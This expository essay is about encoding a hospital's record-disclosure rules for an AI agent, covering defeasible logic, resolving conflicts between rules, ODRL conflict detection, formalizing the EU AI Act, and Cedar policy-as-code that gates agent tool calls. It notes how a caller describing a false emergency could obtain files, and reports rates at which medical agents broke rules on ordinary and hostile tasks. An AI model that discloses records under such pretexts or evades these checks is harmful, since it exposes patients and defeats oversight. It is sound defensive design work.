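There are decent reasons to let a planner break rules and incur penalties. When every available plan breaks some rule, a planner that treats all rules as absolute finds no plan, while one that uses penalties can choose the least bad plan. The program can also report which rule it broke and the penalty, which makes its choices easier to explain. Tummala and Inclezan also suggest simulating how people who don't always obey would behave under a policy, so that policymakers can find its weak points. This seems useful even to a hospital that would never let its agent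 break a rule.

The case against is stronger for rule 1. Suppose a disclosure carries a three-point penalty, and the insurer writes that Holm's claim lapses at noon. In emergency mode the agent would send the file, because that mode puts speed first. If the agent could set the mode itself, anyone who could describe an emergency convincingly could obtain a file. Raising the penalty to 50 doesn't help in that mode, since the planner compares penalties only between equally fast plans. Holm would also bear most of the harm from a disclosure, and she has no say in how large the penalty is.

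Tummala and Inclezan faced the same problem with rules that protect people. They mark certain penalties as high and have the planner reject every plan that incurs one, even in an emergency. In one scenario, this made the car stop for pedestrians whom the earlier version would have driven past. But the car approached the crossing at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone, because the speed limit, unlike the rule to stop, was not protected. An absolute rule prevents only the act it describes, so the planner can still choose closely related dangerous acts that the rule doesn't cover.

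The hospital could make rule 1 absolute in the same way and assign penalty points for breaking lesser rules, such as answering requests in the order they arrive. If no permitted plan remains, the agent should pass the request to a person. Before deployment, the hospital could also run the agent in a simulation where breaking rule 1 only adds ordinary penalty points, and see when the agent breaks it. If most of the violations involve sending allergy lists to ambulance crews, the hospital probably forgot to write an exception for that case.

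## Writing exceptions and resolving conflicts between rules

In classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics, adding a sentence to the rule book isn't enough to make an exception for ambulance crews. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Suppose the hospital writes rule 1 as "if a document is health information and the recipient is outside, the agent may not send it". Vera Holm's discharge letter is health information and the insurer is outside, so the agent may not send it. If Holm's signed consent form then arrives, a clerk would drop that conclusion. In classical logic the conclusion stays, and rule 2 adds the opposite one. Every other statement then follows from the contradiction, as in Chisholm's example.

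Repairing the ban by putting the exceptions inside it would limit it to health information going outside *without consent and without an emergency*. The program would then have to establish that both are absent before it could forbid anything, and whoever thought of another exception would have to reopen rule 1. The list would also never be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* makes this point about laws of nature, where many exceptional cases are ones nobody has met yet and perhaps nobody can imagine. H.L.A. Hart noticed something similar about judges in 1949. An agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of some special circumstance, and the judge has to rule on whatever facts the two sides bring up.

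### Defeasible logic

Defeasible logic allows a program to draw a conclusion and withdraw it when a stronger reason turns up. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe its five ingredients:

- Facts are beyond dispute, for example that note 417 is a psychotherapy note.
- Strict rules, written →, have no exceptions. Every psychotherapy note is health information.
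- Defeasible rules, written ⇒, hold unless there is contrary evidence that is at least as strong.
- Defeaters, written ⇝, can block a conclusion but never establish one. If an animal is heavy, that is a reason not to assume that it flies, but it doesn't show that the animal can't.
- A superiority relation, written >, ranks rules whose conclusions contradict each other.

The hospital's first three rules and their ranking look like this, with "emergency" as shorthand for a recipient who is an emergency clinician treating the patient:

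```
r1: health_information, outside ⇒ ¬permitted
r2: health_information, outside, consent ⇒ permitted
r3: health_information, outside, emergency ⇒ permitted
r2 > r1
r3 > r1
```

A conclusion is *definitely* provable if it is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules alone. It is *defeasibly* provable if it is definitely provable or if it passes three tests:

1. At least one strict or defeasible rule for the conclusion applies, which means that the program has already proved all of the rule's conditions.
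2. The program has shown that the opposite conclusion is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule for the opposite conclusion, including any defeater, either has a condition that the program has shown to be unprovable or ranks below some applicable rule for the conclusion.

Logicians write +∂q when q is defeasibly provable and −∂q when the program can show that it is not. The corresponding signs for definite proof are +Δ and −Δ.

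Before Holm's form arrives, rule 1 applies to her discharge letter and rules 2 and 3 do not, so the program concludes that the agent may not send it. Once the form is in the register, rule 2 applies too. Rule 1 is unchanged and still supports the ban, but rule 2 outranks it, so the agent may send the letter. The old conclusion now fails the third test, because rule 2 opposes it and nothing outranks rule 2.

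In the third test, different rules can overcome different objections. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with the platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur are reasons to call it a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are reasons not to. If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, the program classifies the platypus as a mammal, although neither reason outranks both objections.

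Lam and Hashmi note that a program can compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set, and one early implementation could handle hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules. The procedure is partly a closed-world method. When no fact or rule supports consent, the program treats consent as unprovable and rule 2 as inapplicable. An untyped document such as document 88 is therefore still dangerous in an emergency.

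### Two ways to write rule 4

Rule 4 says that the emergency exception does not cover psychotherapy notes. The hospital could write it so that it only narrows the exception. A defeater in this logic opposes a conclusion and can't name a particular rule, so the drafters give the emergency exception an intermediate conclusion for the defeater to block:

```
r3a: emergency ⇒ emergency_release
r3b: health_information, outside, emergency_release ⇒ permitted
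r4:  psychotherapy_note ⇝ ¬emergency_release
r3b > r1
```

Or the hospital could keep rule 3 as it was and write rule 4 as a separate prohibition that outranks it:

```
r4: health_information, outside, emergency, psychotherapy_note ⇒ ¬permitted
r4 > r3
```

Both versions look like fair readings of the English sentence. For health information going outside the hospital, there are eight combinations of consent, emergency and psychotherapy note:

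| Consent | Emergency | Psychotherapy note | Rule 4 narrows rule 3 | Rule 4 is a separate prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Permitted by rule 2 | **Undecided** |
| Yes | Yes | No | Permitted by rules 2 and 3 | Permitted |
| Yes | No | Yes | Permitted by rule 2 | Permitted |
| Yes | No | No | Permitted by rule 2 | Permitted |
| No | Yes | Yes | Forbidden by rule 1 | Forbidden |
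| No | Yes | No | Permitted by rule 3 | Permitted |
| No | No | Yes | Forbidden by rule 1 | Forbidden |
| No | No | No | Forbidden by rule 1 | Forbidden |

The narrowing version permits five cases and forbids three. The separate prohibition gives the same answers except in the top row, where Dr Pinto is treating Holm in an emergency, asks for note 417, and has Holm's written consent to receive it. There the program first tries to prove that the agent may send the note:

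1. Rules 2 and 3 apply, so there is support for sending it. No strict rule concerns permission, so the second test is no obstacle.
2. Rule 1 opposes sending it, but rule 2 outranks rule 1.
3. Rule 4 also opposes sending it. Rule 3 ranks below rule 4, and nobody has ranked rule 2 against rule 4. This objection stands, so the proof fails.

Then it tries to prove that the agent may not send the note:

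1. Rules 1 and 4 apply, so there is support for the ban.
2. Rule 3 opposes the ban, but rule 4 outranks rule 3.
3. Rule 2 also opposes the ban. Rule 1 ranks below it, and rule 4 is unranked against it. This objection stands too, so the proof fails.

A default-deny engine would block the note, so Holm's signed form would have no effect in the one situation where a delay could hurt her. Ranking rule 2 above rule 4 gives the intended result.

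Small changes in the encoding can change which cases the program can decide. If the drafters leave "emergency" out of the separate prohibition, the case with consent and a psychotherapy note but no emergency becomes undecided as well. If they keep "emergency" but turn the prohibition into a defeater against permission, the program can no longer decide the case with an emergency, a psychotherapy note and no consent. The defeater blocks the permission but can't help rule 1 overcome rule 3, because only strict and defeasible rules can outrank an objection.

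The philosopher John Pollock called these two kinds of exception rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater, like the separate prohibition, is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the usual reason counts in this case. The narrowing version is an example, since it switches rule 3 off without determining whether the note may go. Zurek's *Modeling conflicts between legal rules* uses an argumentation framework called ASPIC+, where the difference affects the outcome. An undercutting argument succeeds whatever its rank, but a rebuttal succeeds only if it is not weaker than the argument it opposes.

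To choose between them, the drafters can ask what should happen when another rule also permits the action. If that permission should survive, as Holm's consent should, the exception should switch off only one rule. But a contradiction can be useful when permissions are added later. Suppose that next year the hospital permits sending health information to approved researchers. Under the narrowing version, researchers would also receive psychotherapy notes. A general ban on sending those notes, ranked above rule 3 and below rule 2, gives the same answers as the narrowing version in all eight current cases. If the research permission is then added, nobody will have ranked it against the ban, so the program will reach no verdict and the engine will refuse until somebody decides, which seems better than sending such sensitive documents automatically.

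A person can check every combination of three conditions by hand. Twenty conditions give about a million combinations, but a computer can still check them all before deployment and list every undecided case for the privacy officer.

### Deciding which rule prevails

Logic does not settle whether rule 2 should outrank rule 4. Late in life, the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen came to think that two equally valid norms can conflict without any logical impossibility. As Carpentier, in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, explains, Kelsen held that the law can resolve such a conflict only if it happens to contain a further rule for doing so, such as "the later law prevails". The hospital therefore has to adopt a method. Five are common, and here is how each handles the undecided case:

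| Method | What it compares | Consent, emergency and psychotherapy note |
|---|---|---|
| More specific rule | The rules' conditions | Undecided |
| Higher authority | Who issued the rules | Undecided, because both rules come from the same policy |
| Later rule | The dates of the rules | Undecided, if the hospital adopted them together |
| Prohibition always wins | Whether a rule forbids or permits | Forbidden |
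| Named priorities | A list that the hospital writes | Whatever the hospital decided |

A rule is more specific than another if every case that meets its conditions also meets the other's, but not the reverse. Zurek points out that nobody can list all possible cases, so his model looks for simple patterns in the conditions. In his example of the ambulance at the park gate, one rule bans vehicles and another admits vehicles in an emergency. The second rule prevails because it has all the conditions of the first plus one more. Applied to the hospital's rules, this method ranks rules 2 and 3 above rule 1, and the separate prohibition above rule 3. It can't compare rule 2 with rule 4, because one mentions consent and the other mentions an emergency and a psychotherapy note. A hospital that computed its priorities this way would therefore leave the same case undecided.

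Lawyers usually try the methods in a fixed order. In Zurek's account, which is based on Polish law, higher authority comes first, then specificity, then date, and an argument from social importance is a last resort. He concedes that the order sometimes fails. A local law may prevail over a national one because it is more specific, and the textbook he relies on does not clearly explain when this happens.

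Choosing the more specific rule and choosing the later rule can easily give different results. Suppose that in 2024 the hospital allowed the agent to send vaccination records to schools when a parent has signed a form. In 2026 the privacy committee decides that no child's records may leave the hospital through the agent. A school then asks for a vaccination record and encloses the signed form. The 2024 permission is more specific, but the 2026 ban is later. Zurek's order puts specificity before date, so the agent sends the record. That is right if the committee forgot about schools, but wrong if it adopted the ban because a school had leaked a class's records.

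The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) concludes that the choice between the special rule and the later rule depends on context. It gives reasons for usually preferring the special rule, which tends to fit the circumstances better and often reflects what the parties wanted. But it also lists considerations on the other side, such as whether applying the special rule would frustrate the purpose of the general one. That is the question to ask about the school, but a program can't answer it from the two rules and their dates, so the committee should state, when it adopts the ban, whether the 2024 permission survives.

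Engineers often prefer the simplest method, in which any prohibition that applies to a request overrides every permission. Cedar, one of the industrial policy languages that Joshi and colleagues discuss, works this way, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same evaluation for the tool calls of AI agents. A reviewer can check each ban by itself because no permission can override it, but a ban can't have its exceptions in separate rules. If the hospital wrote rule 1 as a Cedar prohibition, Cedar would refuse all eight cases. Leaving rule 1 to the default and building rule 4 into the emergency permission, as under Salas and colleagues' semantics for ODRL, gives the intended five permissions and three refusals.

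ODRL lets a policy's author choose how to handle conflicts between rules. According to *Towards Formal Semantics for ODRL Policies*, the author can let permissions override prohibitions, let prohibitions override permissions, or allow no conflicts. HSBC, the bank, regards these settings as a structural gap in the language and proposes an extension. It argues that two engines that resolve conflicts by different, unstandardized methods can reach different conclusions about the same policy. If a hospital exchanges records with a partner clinic, for example, the clinic's software could permit what the hospital's engine would refuse.

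Named priorities, which defeasible logic uses, are the most flexible method. In Lam and Hashmi's sample contract, premium customers normally get a discount, even on special orders, but never on promotional goods. This takes only two priorities, the promotion rule over the premium rule and the premium rule over the special-order rule. A priority only affects rules with contradictory conclusions, so ranking the emergency exception above rule 1 does not affect a separate duty to log every disclosure. But ten bans and ten permissions can produce a hundred conflicting pairs, and whoever writes the rules will overlook some. Zurek adds that which rule is stronger often depends on the circumstances, and mentions a logic by Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor in which priorities are themselves conclusions that other rules can defeat.

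The hospital could sensibly apply the more specific rule by default, use named priorities where specificity gives no answer or a bad one, and refuse when neither settles the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the term skeptical reasoning for drawing neither of two conflicting conclusions, and credulous reasoning for following each as far as consistency allows. The policy engine should be skeptical, but the privacy officer's tool for reviewing undecided cases could be credulous, showing what would happen under either ranking so that a person can choose.

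### Finding conflicts before deployment

Ranking rules is only useful once somebody knows that two rules conflict, and some conflicts don't look like contradictions. "Keep every referral letter for six years" and "erase a patient's data on request" have different conclusions, so a program won't detect the conflict until the ontology specifies that nobody can keep and erase the same letter. Other conflicts depend on whether two classes overlap.

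Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026), in *Denotational Semantics for ODRL*, published a method for the second kind in February 2026. An ODRL constraint has three parts, for example "place", "is part of" and "Europe". The words mean nothing to a program without a knowledge base, which says that France is part of Europe. The method maps each constraint to its denotation, the set of concepts in the knowledge base that satisfy it. "Is part of Europe" denotes Europe and everything the knowledge base places inside it, while "is none of" denotes everything outside the listed concepts. To compare two constraints on the same subject, the program intersects their sets:

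- if the sets share a concept, the verdict is *compatible*;
- if they provably share nothing, the verdict is *conflict*;
- if the knowledge base doesn't contain enough information, the verdict is *unknown*.

In one example, the Bavarian State Library offers digitized German-language manuscripts for noncommercial use within Europe. A French archive asks for access from France, in French, for scientific research.

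| Subject | Library's offer | Archive's request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Within Europe | France | Compatible |
| Language | German | French | Conflict |
| Purpose | Noncommercial | Scientific research | Unknown |

The purpose is unknown because scientific research is classified under research and development, and the vocabulary doesn't specify whether that is commercial. All three constraints must hold, so the conflict over language alone blocks the request, and the archive can see which term to renegotiate. If the archive asked for German instead, the overall verdict would be unknown until somebody clarified the purpose.

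The unknown verdict depends on an open-world reading. Mustafa and colleagues' formal definition, taken literally, would return a conflict over purpose, because the vocabulary doesn't list scientific research as noncommercial. But when they discuss the example, they require proof that scientific research and noncommercial purposes can't overlap. Anyone building such a tool should require the same proof, since a missing link in a vocabulary is weak evidence that two things are separate.

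Within a single policy, the verdicts have the opposite significance. An offer and a request must overlap for a deal to be possible, whereas a permission and a prohibition clash only when they overlap, because both then apply to the same case. If the hospital compares a permission to send billing documents with the ban on sending health information, "compatible" indicates a problem and "conflict" means that the two rules never apply to the same case. The method covers only constraints, and Mustafa and colleagues leave extending it to whole permissions and prohibitions for future work.

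They tested the method on 154 benchmark problems using two independent reasoning programs, Vampire and Z3, which gave the same verdict on every problem. They also checked the main theorems with a proof assistant. These results are good evidence that the logic is consistent and the encoding works. They are weaker evidence about real policies, because the largest knowledge bases in the tests contain ten concepts each.

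The guarantees also hold only if the knowledge base contains no errors, though it may be incomplete. If the hospital's drafters mistakenly declare bills and health information disjoint, the tool reports that the billing permission and rule 1 never apply to the same action, so nobody ranks them. The agent then has no ranking to follow when it has to send a bill that lists a diagnosis. If the drafters had merely forgotten to relate the two classes, the tool would have returned "unknown", and somebody would have checked. Drafters who are unsure whether two classes overlap should therefore leave the relation unspecified, because a false axiom hides the conflict, while a missing one only takes some staff time to review.

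The same caution applies between organizations. The library's place names include Bavaria, while the archive's list covers only countries. When a concept has no counterpart in the other vocabulary, the method returns "unknown" and never reports a false conflict, provided that the mapping between the vocabularies meets certain conditions. In particular, whoever maps a concept must also map everything beneath it. Otherwise, two classes could seem to have nothing in common because the mapping omitted a member they share.

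Another assumption, that different subjects are independent, is false for time limits. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026), in *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies*, give a variant in which the library offers exactly 30 days of metered use (time spent using the manuscript). A second library wants at most ten days of access in total. Checked separately, the limits on total time are compatible, and the result for metered use is unknown because only one side mentions it. Together, the limits cannot all be met, since nobody can use something for 30 days within ten.

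Comparing recurring conditions takes some arithmetic. In the same example, the Bavarian library opens access every 30 days from January 1, 2026, and the other library wants it every 45 days from June 1, 2027. Two such schedules share a date only if the gap between their starting dates is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the two periods. The gap here is 516 days, which is not a multiple of the divisor, 15, so the schedules never coincide. Few people would notice this by reading the two policies. *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three verdicts to constraints with several dimensions and tests them on 256 further problems.

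Once the hospital has found an overlap, it can rank the two rules or remove the overlap. Salas and colleagues describe removing it by cutting the forbidden part out of every permission, which makes the prohibitions redundant, so they can be removed too. The resulting policy has no conflicts between permissions and prohibitions and is easy to compare with another policy. But the hospital should use it only for comparisons and keep the original as its official policy, because it still needs written prohibitions to limit any broad permission added later.

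### Prohibitions without exceptions

Prohibitions with no exceptions would need less of this ranking and checking, but they are fairly rare. International law has a few, known as jus cogens, which the International Law Commission says no special rule can set aside. Even the EU AI Act's list of banned practices, in Article 5, contains a disputed exception.

Suppose the hospital decides that the agent must never send a psychotherapy note outside, with or without consent. Of the eight cases, all four with a psychotherapy note are then forbidden. To apply the ban, the engine needs only the document's type and destination. A caller gains nothing by forging a consent form or describing an emergency, and the privacy officer can predict the verdict without reading any other rule. If the ban had an exception, it would be only as reliable as the program's check that the exception applies.

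An absolute ban gives the wrong answer in cases that the drafters would have excepted had they thought of them. Suppose Holm moves to another city and asks the hospital to forward her notes to her new therapist. The agent refuses, even though she has signed everything and nobody objects. The hospital can reduce the harm by making the ban absolute for the agent but letting the privacy officer send the notes after a phone call. Holm then waits a day, which does little harm. In an emergency at three in the morning, a delay could do much more harm unless someone with authority is available.

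Writing the ban with a strict arrow doesn't necessarily make it absolute. In defeasible logic, a strict rule gives a definite conclusion only if its conditions are also definite. If a defeasible rule classified document 88 as a psychotherapy note, say because it came from the psychiatric ward, the ban on sending it is also defeasible. The ban then competes with the permissions like any other rule. Antoniou and colleagues stress that strict rules do not automatically outrank defeasible ones. The hospital should either have a clerk or a trusted system record the document type as a fact, or explicitly rank the ban above every permission.

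Two absolute rules can also conflict. Suppose the hospital adds a second rule that the agent must never withhold information an emergency clinician needs to save a patient's life. Holm arrives unconscious at the clinic across town, and the only record of what she has taken is in note 417. The engine can prove from one strict rule that the agent must not send the note, and from the other that it must. Both conclusions stand because definite proofs ignore opposing rules and priorities. Unlike in classical logic, the contradiction doesn't spread to other matters, but the engine has no way to choose between the two conclusions.

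Absolute rules that only forbid actions can't conflict like this, because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them. The second rule is worded as a prohibition, but it is a duty to act. The hospital would do better to limit its absolute rules to forbidding actions and to write duties, even very important ones, as defeasible rules that require the agent to call a person when an absolute ban blocks them. This doesn't help Dr Pinto if nobody answers, but if the privacy officer answers, the officer can open note 417 and read out the name of the drug without disclosing the rest of the note.

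## Translating source text into rules and testing the result

Rules 1 to 4 are tidier than most source text. The hospital's handbook probably contains something more like this invented paragraph:

> Staff shall not release health information outside the hospital without the patient's written consent, except to an emergency clinician treating the patient. This does not apply to psychotherapy notes. Staff shall log every release the same day.

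Whoever writes the code has to decide what "this" refers to. If it refers to the emergency exception, Vera Holm can still consent to the release of note 417. If it refers to both exceptions, she can't. If it refers to the whole first sentence, the ban doesn't cover psychotherapy notes at all, which nobody intended. Unless the coder records the choice, later readers will see only the resulting rule.

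### The procedure

Seven steps make such choices easier to find:

1. Split the text into atomic norms, each with one bearer, one action and one operator. The paragraph above contains a ban, two exceptions, a limit on at least one of them, and a duty to log.
2. Link each norm to the sentence it comes from and to the version of the document.
3. Map each term to a class or relation in the ontology, and list the terms that have no definition.
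4. Encode the norm, and record every choice between readings.
5. Check coverage in both directions. Every sentence in the source needs a rule or a reason for having none, and every condition in the code needs a sentence that supports it.
6. Run the rules on cases whose answers somebody has worked out from the source.
7. Ask an expert to approve the readings and the answers. The privacy officer doesn't have to read code for this, but does need to see each source sentence beside a plain restatement of the rule and a few cases that it decides.

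Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, carried out the early steps of translation for a draft of the EU AI Act. They searched for clauses containing "shall" or "shall not", split the duties of AI providers into 118 requirements, and linked these to 46 terms that the draft defined. They also listed 23 terms as possibly needing a definition, including "residual risk" and "human oversight". Such a list shows where a programmer might otherwise invent a meaning. This one still needs checking, because "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "harmonized standards" also appear among the defined terms.

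The same method can compare two documents, such as the handbook and the federal privacy regulation. Hernandez and colleagues look for requirements in one document that are missing from the other, and for partial matches, where the two define a term differently or use words of different strength. If staff "shall" log a release under the regulation but "should" log it under the handbook, the handbook only partly implements the regulation.

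A search for "shall" won't find every rule in the EU AI Act. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025) note in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* that the act grants permissions with "may" and "is empowered to", and that "shall" sometimes creates a legal status instead of a duty. Some duties also depend on what a person believes. Article 20 requires a provider to act when it has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules, so code that tests only whether the system actually breaks them would be wrong.

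### Article 5 in a proof assistant

Lawniczak translated the first three bans in Article 5 of the act by hand into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking logical proofs), using a dyadic deontic logic. Slightly simplified, the ban on manipulation reads:

subliminal_technique(x) ∧ has_consequence(x, harm) ∧ has_purpose(x, distort_behavior) → O(prohibited(x))

The sign ∧ means "and". If system x uses subliminal techniques, causes or may cause harm, and has the purpose of distorting behavior, it ought to be prohibited. A policy engine can block only acts, so it would need one more rule stating that if x is prohibited, selling and using x are prohibited too.

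Lawniczak tested the code on an invented system. One conclusion should have followed from the rules and the system's properties, and an automatic prover duly proved it. Another test left out some of the properties, and a second tool found a counterexample, a situation in which the assumptions were true and the conclusion false. So the logic works as intended. But the code doesn't match the text of Article 5 that the paper prints with it:

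| Article 5 | The code | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Subliminal techniques | Misses a chatbot that lies |
| Distorting behavior is the objective or the effect | Distorting behavior is the purpose | Misses unintended distortion |
| Significant harm | Physical or psychological harm | Misses financial harm, includes minor harm |
| Vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | Age or disability | Misses people in debt |
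| Social scoring by anyone | Social scoring for public authorities | Misses private companies |
| Evaluating or classifying people | Evaluating their trustworthiness | Misses other kinds of score |

These differences all match the wording of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the act, so Lawniczak probably encoded the draft. That hardly matters in an experiment about which logics suit the act, but a compliance tool using the same rules would wrongly allow a private company's social scoring system.

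A coverage check would have revealed the problem. The proofs could not, because a prover works only with what is in the code. The check would have shown that the code has no rule for "deceptive" and that the text has no sentence about the public authorities mentioned in the code. A version date on each link would then have pointed to the cause.

Article 20 requires providers to correct a system that doesn't comply. To fit the pattern of Chisholm's example, Lawniczak also adds that the provider of a compliant system *must not* take corrective action, a ban that the quoted article doesn't contain. Lawniczak acknowledges in a footnote a suggestion that "need not" may be more appropriate. Under "must not", a company would break the rule by correcting a system that already complied.

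### Comparing nine translations

A single translation, by a person or a model, doesn't show where another translator would have chosen differently. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, generate several translations and compare the decisions that follow from them. The method is easiest to see with two readings of the handbook paragraph, where ∨ means "or" and each formula says when the agent may send a document:

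- Only the emergency exception excludes notes: consent ∨ (emergency ∧ ¬note)
- Both exceptions exclude notes: (consent ∨ emergency) ∧ ¬note

The formulas disagree exactly when the document is a psychotherapy note and there is consent, whether or not there is an emergency. The upper formula permits sending a note with consent, but the lower never permits sending one. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula, can find such patterns among far more conditions than a person could check. Vernie and Grabmair call each minimal pattern of disagreement an edge case.

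Their study had four stages:

1. Nine language models each translated ten provisions of EU law into trees of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. The provisions covered data protection, consumer contracts, digital markets, state aid and other subjects, and the result was 90 formalizations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 matched conditions that expressed the same legal concept in different trees. The researchers chose it because its matches were the most consistent over repeated runs.
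3. For each pair of formalizations of the same provision, the solver searched for edge cases, using the most detailed conditions that the two trees shared.
4. Software grouped similar edge cases and selected 148, which Claude Opus 4.6 turned into short stories for a legal expert to judge.

Of the 360 pairs, 304 had enough matched structure for a useful comparison. About half of these gave the same answer in every case. The rest disagreed, with up to 58,283 edge cases in a single pair. The amount of structure two trees shared was almost unrelated to the number of edge cases, with a rank correlation of 0.09 (0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings). Even among the pairs with the most shared structure, 58% disagreed in at least one case.

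The correlation may understate the value of similarity. When two trees share more conditions, the solver has more of them to combine, so one misplaced "or" can produce many more edge cases. The pairs also aren't independent, because each formalization appears in eight of them. Still, it seems safe to conclude that two diagrams can look almost identical and decide a case differently, and that a reviewer who compares only the diagrams will miss the difference. Vernie and Grabmair note that David Graus, who compared model-written rules with a human-written standard in 2026, also found cases where the structure was similar but the outcomes differed.

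Gemini 3.1 Pro's formalizations disagreed with the others in 71% of pairs, and Qwen 3.5's in 32%. These rates don't measure quality, because the formalizations that disagree with the rest may be the ones that match the law.

### The clause that split the models

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorize individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits. The same sentence exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets", then continues after an "or" with "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

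In one of the 148 stories, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from the shape of a face. Nobody uses it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The formalizations by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit the system, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 do not. The ninth formalization, by DeepSeek-V3.2, had no matching fork at this point and belonged to neither group.

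The four permissive formalizations treat the phrases on either side of the "or" as separate exceptions, so police use alone is enough for an exception. The four that prohibit the system require both conditions.

Legal commentators also disagree about this clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's guidelines recognize one exception, for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets, including for law enforcement. Its other examples include labelling data so that a recruitment algorithm doesn't disadvantage an ethnic group. Freshfields, a law firm, also reads the guidelines as reaching beyond law enforcement, for example to sorting medical images by skin color. AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, a statement by 21 organizations, says it is wrong to suggest that the exception applies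 outside law enforcement.

Setting the readings side by side shows that the models and the commentators disagree about different cases:

| Labels or filters a lawfully acquired dataset? | Law enforcement? | Models: either is enough | Models: both needed | Commission guidelines | Civil-society statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
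| No | Yes | Allowed | Banned | Probably banned | Probably banned |
| No | No | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The models disagree about police use without a lawfully acquired dataset, while the commentators disagree about labelling outside police work. Vernie and Grabmair are right that the clause is contested, but both published readings seem to favor a ban in the story about the face system. The act's explanatory notes leave some doubt. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*, the exception should also cover *categorizing* lawfully acquired datasets, and the story doesn't mention how the police obtained the faces. In the table, neither group of models reached the Commission's reading.

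The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice, so more careful coding can't settle which reading is right. Until the court rules, anyone encoding the clause should record which reading they chose and who approved it. Treating every disputed case as banned is the cautious choice, but it would stop a company from labelling its own images by race to find out whether its product works worse for some people.

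### Errors that every translation shares

The solver reports only disagreements. If all nine formalizations contain the same mistake, they agree, and no edge case appears.

Vernie and Grabmair found the same mistake in two models' formalizations of a directive on unfair contract terms. The directive applies only to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not negotiated only if the seller had both drafted it in advance and failed to prove that negotiation took place, while GLM-5.1 accepted either condition. Comparing the formalizations exposed this difference, and the researchers judged GLM-5.1's version to be the correct one of the two. But both models made advance drafting part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", while the directive gives it only as one situation in which a term always counts as not individually negotiated. The comparison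 could not reveal this shared mistake, which the researchers identified from the directive and official guidance.

Models trained on much the same text are quite likely to make the same mistakes. In this study they were also given only the provision, without the definitions, explanatory notes or guidelines that a lawyer would consult. The hospital's models could easily share a mistake too. Suppose nine models translate the handbook and all of them map "written consent" to a database field called "consent", which staff also tick after a phone call. All nine rule sets would allow Holm's letter to be released with only spoken consent, and the solver would report no problem.

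Nobody measured how faithfully the stories express the edge cases, so an expert could give a sound answer to a story that misrepresents the disagreement it was based on.

### A generator and two critics

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have a model write the rules and then revise them in response to criticism. The output is a set of rules in Cedar. The pipeline works like this:

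1. A program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, a list of the actions and data fields that a rule may mention.
2. Gemini 3 Pro drafts rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents.
3. A "hard critic", which is ordinary software, checks for syntax errors, fields missing from the schema, contradictions, and rules that have no effect.
4. A "soft critic", made of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the source.
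5. The criticism goes back to the generator, which revises the rules until they pass.

The hard critic would detect a misspelled field but accept a well-formed rule that forbids the wrong thing. Only the soft critic compares the rules with the source, and its assessment is the output of another model. Mondl and colleagues call the resulting policies "formally verified", but this applies to their form, not their faithfulness to the source policy.

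They tested the pipeline on the medical policy from Hong and colleagues' study. They counted 88 rules in it, 23 of which the earlier team had enforced with hand-written code. Comments in the Cedar files give a total of 56 items in the policy, so such totals depend on what counts as one rule. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe some further restrictions from the earlier team's software, because the policy text didn't contain them.

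The documentation of the Cedar rules is a good model for the hospital. Each rule has a tag identifying the policy paragraph or line of code it came from, and comments list what the rules omit, including whole sections on how the agent should present itself and reason about medicine. Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules, but give no count. The Cedar rules draw on 17 numbered items, according to their tags.

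### What the block rates measure

Mondl and colleagues evaluated the rules by replaying recorded runs of medical agents and noting which runs the rules would have blocked. A "write" is an attempt to add something to a patient's record, such as a prescription or a test order.

| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that broke one of the 23 rules | Runs blocked by the Cedar rules | Runs with a write that the Cedar rules blocked |
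|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 39% | 30% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Specific tools | 23% | 58% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Specific tools with hand-coded checks | 0% | 56% | 85 of 86 |
| Hostile | Raw web requests | 78% | 72% | 34 of 34 |
| Hostile | Specific tools | 62% | 82% | 33 of 33 |
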